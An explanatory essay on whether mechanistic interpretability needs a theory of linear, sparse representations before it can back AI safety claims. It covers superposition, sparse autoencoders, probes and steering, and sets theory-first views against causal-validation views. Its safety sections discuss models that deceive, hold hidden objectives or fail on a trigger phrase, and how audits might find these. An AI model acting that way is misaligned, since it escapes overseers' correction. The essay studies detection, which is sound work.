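# Does interpretability need a theory of how neural networks represent things?

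## What interpretability assumes about how networks represent things

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers using millions or billions of stored values (the weights) to produce an output. For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next word. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples, so the people who build a network can print out every number in it and still not know what any of them is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the most ambitious branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, as an attempt to reverse-engineer the whole computation, if possible into something as explicit as pseudocode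 (an informal outline of a program).

Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, but a developer may want to make a safety claim, which is a claim about a model's dispositions on untested inputs. An example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective that would emerge in an untried situation. Looking inside the model could help support such a claim if researchers have the right idea of how the network stores information. Much current work assumes that the network represents each concept as a direction in a space of numbers, and that only a few concepts are present at a time.

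Researchers disagree about what would justify the idea that networks represent things in a linear and sparse way. Some think researchers must derive it from how networks learn before anything built on it can support a safety claim. Others think it is enough that findings based on it hold up in experiments on the network and predict what the model does. The phrase "linear and sparse" covers several assumptions, and some of them could be false even if the others are true.

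### Activations, features and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers called the *activation*. In a large language model, this list has thousands of numbers for each word or word fragment. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, three specify a point in a room, and $d$ numbers specify a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. It often helps to picture the activation as an arrow from the origin to that point. Lengths, angles and the addition of arrows work the same way in a thousand dimensions as on paper.

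A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents and may use in its computation, such as a text being in French or an image containing a dog's snout. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. The first counts every function of the input as a feature, which would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a real regularity that a network found before people did, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. They leaned towards the third, which uses neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. It defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate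 one neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves instead define features as the units of a representation that don't break down into simpler independent factors. The lack of an agreed definition becomes a problem when somebody makes a claim about *all* features.

The simplest arrangement would give every feature its own neuron. Some networks have such neurons, but many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. This is especially common in language models. So researchers consider any direction, not just those of single neurons. To measure how far an activation $h$ points along a direction $w$, they take the dot product $w \cdot h$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This readout is large when $h$ and $w$ point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point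 in opposite directions.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space, or as small flat subspaces of it. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, an activation in which several features are present is a weighted sum,

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input. Only the step from the strengths to the activation is linear: double the strength and the contribution doubles, and contributions from different features add.

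The idea behind the linear representation hypothesis is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that they could do a kind of arithmetic with the vectors a network had learned for words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The example became famous, but the general pattern was less reliable. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger one. The hypothesis's name caught on only after 2022. They counted 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

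### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a few thousand is far too few for everything that a language model seems to keep track of. *Superposition* is the proposed way round this: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite orthogonal (not quite at right angles). A case small enough to check by hand has three features in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart:

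$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The dot product of any two different directions is $-0.5$. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. The last column of the table applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features present | Activation | Readouts along $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | After clipping negatives |
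|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only feature 1 present, the other two readouts should be zero but are $-0.5$. This is *interference*, a false signal that one feature produces on another's direction because the two directions overlap. Here it is negative, so clipping removes it and the answer is exact. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each subtracts half from the other's readout, and clipping cannot restore that half. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every readout is zero.

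The arrangement therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent, so few occur together. Sparsity also helps identify which features produced an activation. In this example, strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce exactly the same activation, because adding the same amount of all three features changes nothing. Someone who knows that few features are ever present can choose the first. They can even recover two features correctly, which dot products and clipping fail to do, by searching for the smallest set of positive strengths that adds up to the activation. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies such recoveries.

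Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They made up data in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to squeeze the features through a narrower layer and rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a list of constants that lets the network suppress small amounts of noise. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were absent. When they were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. For three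 equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the worked example. Superposition is never beneficial without the ReLU.

The experimenters built sparse features into that data, so the result shows what networks do when data has such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that researchers can measure superposition exactly only in such toy models, because they need to know the true features, which nobody knows for a real model. Researchers infer that large language models use superposition from neurons that respond to a mix of inputs and from the success of methods that assume it.

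The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions are needed to read features with dot products, a method called linear readout. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, and every readout must be correct to within a fixed error, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as $k^2 \log m$, so doubling $k$ roughly quadruples it. If any decoding method is allowed, it grows only as $k \log(m/k)$.

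### Sparse autoencoders

Under superposition the neurons do not line up with the features, and neither does any other set of $d$ perpendicular axes. Something has to find a longer list of directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $f$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

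$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

The $d_i$ are the dictionary directions, usually of length 1. Training adjusts both steps to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each strength, so the SAE uses a direction only where doing so lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each activation, setting the others to zero.

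Two numbers describe the outcome. *L0* is the average number of dictionary directions that the SAE uses per activation. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the average activation. The score falls as the SAE is allowed to use more directions, but in large models some of the activation still goes unexplained. Researchers call this remainder dark matter.

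The three-feature example shows one way a remainder can arise. Suppose an SAE has exactly the right dictionary, $w_1, w_2, w_3$, and its encoder takes dot products and clips negative values to zero. It reconstructs one feature alone perfectly, using one direction. When two features occur together, it gives each a strength of 0.5, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. No choice of encoder weights lets a single step of this kind get all the one-feature and two-feature cases right. An SAE can therefore have a good dictionary and still reconstruct imperfectly. The training objective or the TopK rule also imposes a low L0, so having few active directions in an SAE does not by itself establish that the underlying network works with few features at a time.

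Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, first applied SAEs to language models in 2023. Both groups reported dictionaries with many directions that people could make sense of. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Reading directions and intervening on them

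An SAE proposes directions. To find out what a direction has to do with the model's behaviour, researchers rely mostly on four simple techniques.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. If it predicts the label well on new inputs, the activation contains the information in a linearly readable form. The result depends heavily on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

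*Ablation* means removing something from the activation and recording what happens to the output. To ablate a direction $r$ of length 1, researchers subtract the activation's component along it, $h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$, which makes the readout along $r$ zero.

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies all or part of an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the second run continue. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Italy and another is about France. The experimenter copies the part of the activation thought to encode the country from the France run into the Italy run. If that part does encode the country, the answer should change from Rome to Paris. In more formal work, this replacement is called an interchange intervention.

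*Steering* adds a vector $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector may come from an SAE, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. When researchers raised the strength of the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), most steering methods assume that the length of an activation's projection onto a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present.

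### The claims inside "linear and sparse"

These techniques test different claims, but people often treat success with one technique as evidence for all the claims. The table lists each claim with an observation that would count against it.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Linear readout.** A dot product with one fixed direction recovers the feature. | A more flexible probe recovers the feature on new inputs, and every linear probe does clearly worse. |
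| **Linear change.** Adding one fixed vector changes the feature and leaves unrelated features alone. | The same vector works on some inputs and fails or backfires on others, or it changes unrelated features as well. |
| **Use.** Later layers of the model compute with this direction. | Removing or swapping the component makes no difference on inputs where the feature should matter, and no second copy elsewhere explains the null result. |
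| **One dimension.** A single number captures the feature. | Interventions on a plane or curve change the behaviour as predicted, and interventions on any single direction do not. |
| **Sparsity.** Few features are active at once. | Faithful reconstruction takes a large share of the dictionary for ordinary inputs, whatever dictionary one tries. |
| **Universality.** All features have this form. | One feature that the model demonstrably uses has some other form. |

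Reading a feature from an activation and changing that feature can involve different directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose the model writes "cat" into the activation as $(1, 0)$ and "happy" as $(1, 1)$. Reading "cat" along $(1, 0)$ then gives 1 even for a text that is only happy. Reading along $(1, -1)$ instead gives 1 for "cat" and exactly 0 for "happy", and $(0, 1)$ does the reverse. Readout is perfect even though the features' writing directions are 45 degrees apart and "cat" is read along a different direction from the one used to write it. Each feature's reading direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' writing directions. Because reading and writing directions can differ, there need not be an answer to whether the encoder or the decoder of an SAE holds a feature's "true" direction.

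Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach a similar conclusion by considering a change of coordinates for the activations. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, for some invertible matrix $A$, a steering vector $v$ has to become $Av$ to have the same effect, while a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same reading. Although the two have the same number of entries, they transform differently, so measuring the angle between them requires an assumption about which coordinates are right. Their example is a well-known study by Andy Arditi and colleagues of a "refusal direction", which affects whether a chat model declines a request. Arditi's team added the vector to activations, where its length matters, and in separate experiments projected it out, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues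 accept each as sound. They object only to treating the two as evidence for the same claim.

The step from readout to use is the one that matters most for safety, and a probe cannot take it. Information can sit in an activation without affecting anything downstream. Lee and colleagues build the distinction into a definition meant to make the hypothesis testable. One first names a model, a place in it, a feature and a set of inputs. The feature $y$ is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ achieve

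$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(Wh + b,\ y)\,\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

that is, if a linear readout makes an average error $\ell$ no larger than a tolerance fixed in advance. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output. A result obtained for one choice of model, place, feature and inputs then says nothing automatically about another.

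Some features evidently need more than one dimension. Several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which requires two dimensions. This contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction, but is consistent with the weaker hypothesis that features occupy flat subspaces.

People who work with SAEs also tend to assume, often without noticing, that each feature is one number, that a dot product recovers it, and that the activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction. The third assumption does not follow from the first two. Suppose a layer represents a thousand cities in a fifty-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for attributes such as size, wealth and latitude. Some later computations look up facts about Lisbon and read the Lisbon direction. Others use only the size, which they treat like the size of a house or a company,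 and read the size direction. Both kinds of feature are single numbers, and a dot product recovers either well enough when few cities are present at a time. The activation can be written as a sum over cities or as a sum over attributes, but adding the two sums counts everything twice. So no single dictionary can sum to the activation and also have strengths equal to all the quantities that the model's computations read. An SAE returns one dictionary per layer, so it will make one kind of computation look simple and the other look complicated. Refuting the assumption for a real model would require finding two such overlapping families of features and showing by intervention that later layers read both.

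### Weak and strong forms

Most of the dispute is about the universality row of the table. Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, set out the two ends of the range in his August 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and uses "feature" for what the direction represents, so that his terms don't presuppose an answer. In the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, some or many of the features that a network uses are atoms. In the strong form, all or the vast majority of them are, so the network's computation consists of operations on atoms and nothing else of importance.

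Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative. Finding many linear features is little evidence that all features are linear, since current methods look for linear ones. Lee and colleagues observe that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because it claims only that some features are linear, and a defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of them. They conclude that it is hardly a hypothesis until someone specifies which features, in which model and at which layer. In their classification of the literature, by far the longest list is of papers that use the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

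The strong form is easier to refute in principle. One nonlinear feature would be enough, or a good number of them if the claim is only about the "vast majority" of features. In practice, a defender can avoid refutation here too, by redescribing a circle as two linear features. Elhage and colleagues themselves note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Structure that no list of features could capture would be more damaging. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) considers that possibility. On the simple hypothesis, an activation is a bag of features that records which ones are present but not how they relate, and most computer programs need richer data structures than that.

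Smith separates out one more assumption, monosemanticity, which is that each atom has a single meaning that a person can grasp in isolation. This could fail even if the strong form were true. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. The counter is a definite variable, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a person can understand it only by understanding the loop. A network might devote atoms to variables like this, and people who judge SAE directions by the texts that activate them would find those atoms meaningless.

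The strong form and monosemanticity imply that a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the model. Researchers could then assess a model's safety by listing all its features and checking whether any is dangerous. Smith doubts that the catalogue can be complete, partly because a system may act on something that it doesn't represent anywhere. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, chooses many of its chess moves by searching through long sequences of possible replies. The reason it prefers one move may be the outcome of the whole search, which no internal variable records. A system's goals could also be unrepresented. An animal can effectively pursue having offspring through many separate habits, without representing that aim.

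How much of this a safety argument has to assume depends on what it sets out to show. The weak form is enough to detect deception, because this takes only one direction that tracks it and an intervention confirming that the model uses that direction. Concluding that a model has no hidden objective because none appears in a catalogue of its atoms requires assuming that any such objective would have appeared there in a recognisable form. That assumption depends on the strong form, monosemanticity, and a method that finds all the atoms.

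## The argument that safety claims need theory first

A catalogue of features that contains nothing deceptive supports a claim of honesty only if the assumptions behind the catalogue hold. Some researchers want a *learning-theoretic justification* for those assumptions. This means a derivation, from the data, the architecture and the training process, of when a network's representations will have the assumed form. At its strictest, the argument for demanding one has four premises:

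1. Safety claims concern inputs that nobody has tested, and they often assert that something is absent.
2. Tests cover only the inputs and interventions that somebody has tried.
3. Extending a result from tested cases to untested ones takes a reason to think that the decomposition of the network is right (its parts are the ones the network computes with) and complete (nothing outside those parts can change the behaviour in question).
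4. Only an account of how data and training shape representations can supply that reason.

If all four are true, no finding that assumes a form of representation can support a safety claim until somebody has derived that form from a theory of learning.

### Claims about what is absent

One clear instance is enough to show that a model deceives its users, but to show that it never will, an auditor has to rule out every mechanism that could produce deception, including those nobody has thought of. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda asks how an auditor who found no deception would know they hadn't missed it, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and used to believe that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now expects neither interpretability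 nor behavioural testing to provide them for superintelligent systems without substantial breakthroughs.

Many useful safety claims are more modest. A monitor that catches some deceptive conversations is worth having even if it misses others. One commenter on Nanda's essay argued that developers may only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which requires far less than a full inventory of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, so that it doesn't have to guarantee safety alone. Premise 1 is true of claims such as "this model has no hidden objective", and the rest of the argument applies only to claims of that kind.

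### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose a developer runs a model on 10,000 independent test inputs, chosen at random from the kind that users send, and sees no failures. If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of such inputs, the probability of a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

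The bound no longer applies when the inputs change. Suppose the model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which now occurs in one prompt in ten million. The chance that any of the 10,000 tests contains it is about 0.1%. If the phrase later appears in one prompt in a hundred, a billion uses will produce ten million failures. An attacker who knows the phrase can cause a failure every time.

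Tests on a model's internals are limited in the same way, and the experimenter also has to choose an intervention for each input. With a dictionary of 10,000 directions, the experimenter could ablate any of about 50 million pairs or 167 billion triples. Combinations matter because two directions may each be enough to produce a behaviour, so that removing only one changes nothing.

A component can also pass the usual tests without having the role that researchers assign to it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. It warns that researchers cannot assign a meaning to a head just because the head matters for the output, contains decodable information, and has ablation effects that an experimenter can reverse. They also need interventions matched to the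 claimed role.

Instead of sampling at random, developers can search for inputs that make the model fail, and they can look inside it for signs of trouble that haven't yet reached the output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability can anticipate failures in this way if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Searching usually finds more failures per test than random sampling does. But developers can't estimate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing unless they know how often it would find failures that exist. Similarly, an internal warning sign helps with unseen failures only if they arise through the mechanism that developers are watching.

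### From tested cases to untested ones

An explanation of a network can pass every test we run and still be incomplete. For example, networks A and B each take three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are either 0 or 1. Network A computes $x_1 + x_2$, and network B computes $x_1 + x_2 + 100\,x_3$. If $x_3$ is 0 in every test, A and B give the same outputs and respond identically to every intervention on the parts that represent $x_1$ and $x_2$. An explanation of B in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone will pass all these tests and be right about both parts, but its predictions will be too low by 100 whenever $x_3$ is 1.

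Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing and evaluation cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that risks often arise in edge cases, so an interpretation that fails to anticipate them is far less useful for safety.

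One way to avoid having to understand a whole model is to discard the parts nobody understands. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, a commenter proposed that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the remaining 0.1% and any deception in it. The question would then be how much performance the model loses, which is easy to measure, rather than whether it contains hidden mechanisms. This proposal depends on a strict meaning of "understand". Another participant replied that an SAE's reconstruction could let unexplained content through in the exact strengths of its features, or in directions that don't quite mean what people think. A third estimated that existing explanations cover at most 20 to 50% of the small parts of models they address.

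It may also be possible to limit what the unexplained part can do without explaining it. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, say that current tools cannot guarantee anything about what they miss, and they propose a research programme to change this. Split an activation into $c$, the part that a simplified description keeps, and $u$, the part that it leaves out. Let $X$ be some quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability of a dangerous answer. The kind of guarantee they want is

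$$|X(c+u) - X(c)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted } u.$$

If $\varepsilon$ were small enough, the auditor would not need to know what $u$ contains. For network B, any description that leaves out $x_3$ has an $\varepsilon$ of at least 100, so anyone trying to prove a small bound would discover the problem.

Even if $u$ is small, later layers can amplify it. If each of 30 layers can at most double a difference, the worst-case bound is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times the original difference. Greenspan and colleagues hope to improve on this bound by using ideas from renormalisation, a set of techniques that physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one and work out which details stop mattering. They acknowledge that a detail may shrink as the description gets coarser and still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. They also expect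 that guarantees proved for idealised networks may weaken in real ones, and that worst-case guarantees may be out of reach in some regimes.

Premise 3 therefore needs a small correction. An auditor can rely on an incomplete account of the network, but needs some reason to believe that what it omits cannot produce the behaviour in question.

### Three meanings of "theory"

When researchers say that interpretability lacks theory, they may have any of three projects in mind.

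A *theory of learning* would explain why training produces a certain structure, such as why a network trained to predict text should end up with sparse features along fixed directions. Premise 4 calls for this kind of theory.

A *theory of recovery* would establish whether a method can find a structure that is there. Its central concept is identifiability, which means that the available evidence allows only one answer, apart from stated differences that are harmless. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question of whether methods agree with each other from the harder question of whether any of them recovers the true factors.

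A *theory of causal claims* would define what it means for part of a network to represent a variable or cause a behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that attempts to ground the field in the mathematics of causality have not yet produced a standard set of parts to intervene on.

A theory of learning would not be enough for a safety claim, even if it were necessary, because it would leave other questions open. Suppose somebody proved that training always produces the three-feature arrangement in the worked example of superposition. Different feature strengths could still give the same activation, so recovering the strengths would require another result about how many features occur together. Knowing the strengths would still not show which of them the later layers use.

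### Whether only a theory of learning will do

The two tiny networks also show what a theory of learning could contribute. Suppose a network computes the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ and learns by plain gradient descent on its squared error. On an example with correct answer $y$ and network output $\hat y$, the third weight changes by

$$\Delta w_3 = -2\eta\,(\hat y - y)\,x_3,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $x_3$ was 0 throughout training, $w_3$ never changed. Anyone who knows that it started at 0.01 knows that this network is not B, without ever testing an input in which $x_3$ is 1. This is the kind of inference that premise 4 has in view, and no number of tests with $x_3 = 0$ could replace it.

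In a network this small, however, one could look at $w_3$ directly. The word "only" in premise 4 is the argument's weakest point, because there are other ways to support a conclusion about untested cases.

The main rival to theory is a regularity established by experiment alone. Astronomers used Kepler's laws to predict the positions of the planets for decades before Newton derived the laws from gravity. Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume, came from measurement, and so did the discovery that it becomes inaccurate at high pressures. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) places both among the simple empirical laws of physics and lists counterparts for neural networks. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's average loss to its size, training data and training computation. Simon and colleagues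 also observe that steam engines preceded thermodynamics and that people built aeroplanes by trial and error before there was a mature theory of flight.

An experimental law works best when new cases lie between old ones, or when it breaks down gradually. A gas law that holds at two measured pressures, for example, will very likely hold at a pressure between them. Prompts do not lie along a single scale, and attackers can choose the ones that cause failures. Laws about averages also reveal almost nothing about rare failures. If a model fails on one prediction in ten million, and its loss on that prediction rises by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.000001.

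Experimenters can get closer to what safety requires by testing the auditing method as well as the model. They can train models with hidden objectives and count how often auditors who haven't been told the objectives find them. If a method succeeded on all of 50 such models, the calculation used above would put its miss rate at no more than about 6%, with 95% confidence. This would be a reason to take a negative finding seriously, and it needs no theory of learning. The estimate applies only to similar models, though, and an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Much experimental work also remains to be done, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested.

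A theory of learning would face a similar gap. A theorem about training applies to a real model only if its assumptions about the data and the training process hold there, which researchers have to check by measurement. Simon and colleagues say that no one has so far found a simple way to characterise the data networks train on. A theorem that training *usually* yields sparse linear features would also not rule out exceptions. Theory can let a safety claim rest on assumptions that are easier to check, as in the example with $w_3$, but the claim still requires some inference from what has been observed to what has not.

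Another alternative is formal proof about the finished model, which requires no account of training. Checking a model on every prompt of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about $10^{47}$ runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a method that takes far less computation. The researcher uses an understanding of the mechanism to sort the inputs into groups, finds an easily computed approximation of the model's behaviour for each group, and then bounds the approximation's worst-case error. If the researcher has misunderstood the mechanism, the proof remains valid but the bound becomes loose. An assumption about representation can therefore be useful here without being justified first.

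*Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 talk, identifies unstructured noise as the approach's remaining bottleneck. Where the weights have no pattern to exploit, a proof must either cover cases one by one or rely on worst-case bounds. A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what it means for a model to have no hidden objective.

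Premise 4 is thus too strong. A comparative version is better supported: knowing why a structure arises gives a reason to expect it in the next model that a record of past successes does not. This is close to the reasoning behind PIRAMID, a research division of the organisation Principles of Intelligence that applies statistical physics to interpretability. Its researchers worry that a method tied to today's empirical probes may fail after fine-tuning, or when a model generalises in a new way or learns a hidden strategy. They think a method grounded in broader principles of learning has a better chance of still working in such cases.

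### What the advocates of theory claim

The main research programmes that call for more theory do not conclude that safety claims must wait for it. Sharkey and colleagues argue in their review that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations. They note that a feature has no agreed definition, and that it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. If it is merely useful, there may be better ways than SAEs to divide a network into parts. But they say progress is possible without foundations, since even confused concepts can be useful in practice. They consider theories of why networks generalise a promising source of foundations, but note that these theories either have not produced mathematical objects that are easy to use for interpretability or have not been connected to it.

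Simon and colleagues want a "mechanics" of learning, which would derive the behaviour of networks from the equations of training. They list four assumptions of interpretability research that such a theory should formalise and, where necessary, challenge: linearity, sparsity, locality (features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network) and compositionality (complex computations consist of simpler modules). They want to know when each assumption holds, when it fails, and in what sense it follows from the data and the training process. They call the relation between interpretability and learning mechanics symbiotic, with interpretability supplying phenomena for theorists to explain. This is a much weaker claim than saying interpretability has to wait for theory. They also expect that a first-principles understanding of large language models will take considerable time.

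The theory they describe would not obviously meet the demands of premise 4, even when finished. It mainly describes coarse statistics, and favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. *Interpretability through two lenses* recommends a physics-style search for universal principles. A commenter on that essay similarly objected that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to break its rules, an account that averages over millions of parameters will miss the event that safety work has to prevent.

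Greenspan and colleagues, several of whom work at Principles of Intelligence, seek worst-case guarantees. But they allow that where no proof is available, an experiment can sometimes show that fine details don't matter. PIRAMID likewise combines a theory group with a group that builds tools and a third that creates synthetic datasets with a known structure, on which researchers can test both the theory and the tools. In *Statistical localization in disordered systems*, Dmitry Vaintrob, who leads the theory group, says he has become more hopeful about a formal notion of robust interpretability, but he does not present it as a result.

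*Developmental interpretability* studies how structure forms during training. It draws on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they explain the data, the theory assigns each candidate region of settings a score of approximately

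$$F = nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the learner favours the region with the lowest score. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss, and $\lambda$ measures the effective complexity of the solution. Take a simple solution with $L = 0.12$ and $\lambda = 5$, and a complex one with $L = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 50$. With 10,000 examples the simple solution has the lower score. Beyond about 22,500 the complex one does, so the favoured solution changes abruptly as the data grow. Researchers in this area try to understand training as a series of such transitions. Real networks learn by gradient descent and not by Bayesian weighing, so whether the same transitions occur in them is a matter for experiment.

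Researchers from this programme come closest to the strict version. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that testing is not enough to assure safety, and that the field needs statistical foundations linking the structure of the data, the structure inside models, and how models generalise, in order to move beyond evaluation to a mathematical science of alignment. On this view, an interpretability finding could still count as some evidence of safety before the foundations exist. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* goes further, claiming that nobody can know whether a language model has learned misaligned goals until it misbehaves. If that were true, a theory of learning could not provide the assurance either.

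## The argument that causal tests and successful prediction are enough

On the opposing view, researchers can rely on a finding about a network without knowing why training produced what they found. They need causal validation, which means changing the network's internals and checking that its behaviour changes as the finding predicts, and they need successful predictions about new cases. The argument has four premises:

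1. A claim about a mechanism is warranted if interventions on the mechanism have the effects that the claim predicts.
2. Predicting cases that played no part in forming an explanation guards against explanations that merely fit the data they came from.
3. Working sciences have often relied on well-tested regularities long before anyone derived them.
4. An approximation that is strictly false can support a limited claim, if researchers have measured its error in the setting where they use it.

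Google DeepMind's interpretability team defended a view of this kind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025). The team explains why it gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for problems it expects in future ones. Lewis Smith, who doubted the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, is a co-author.

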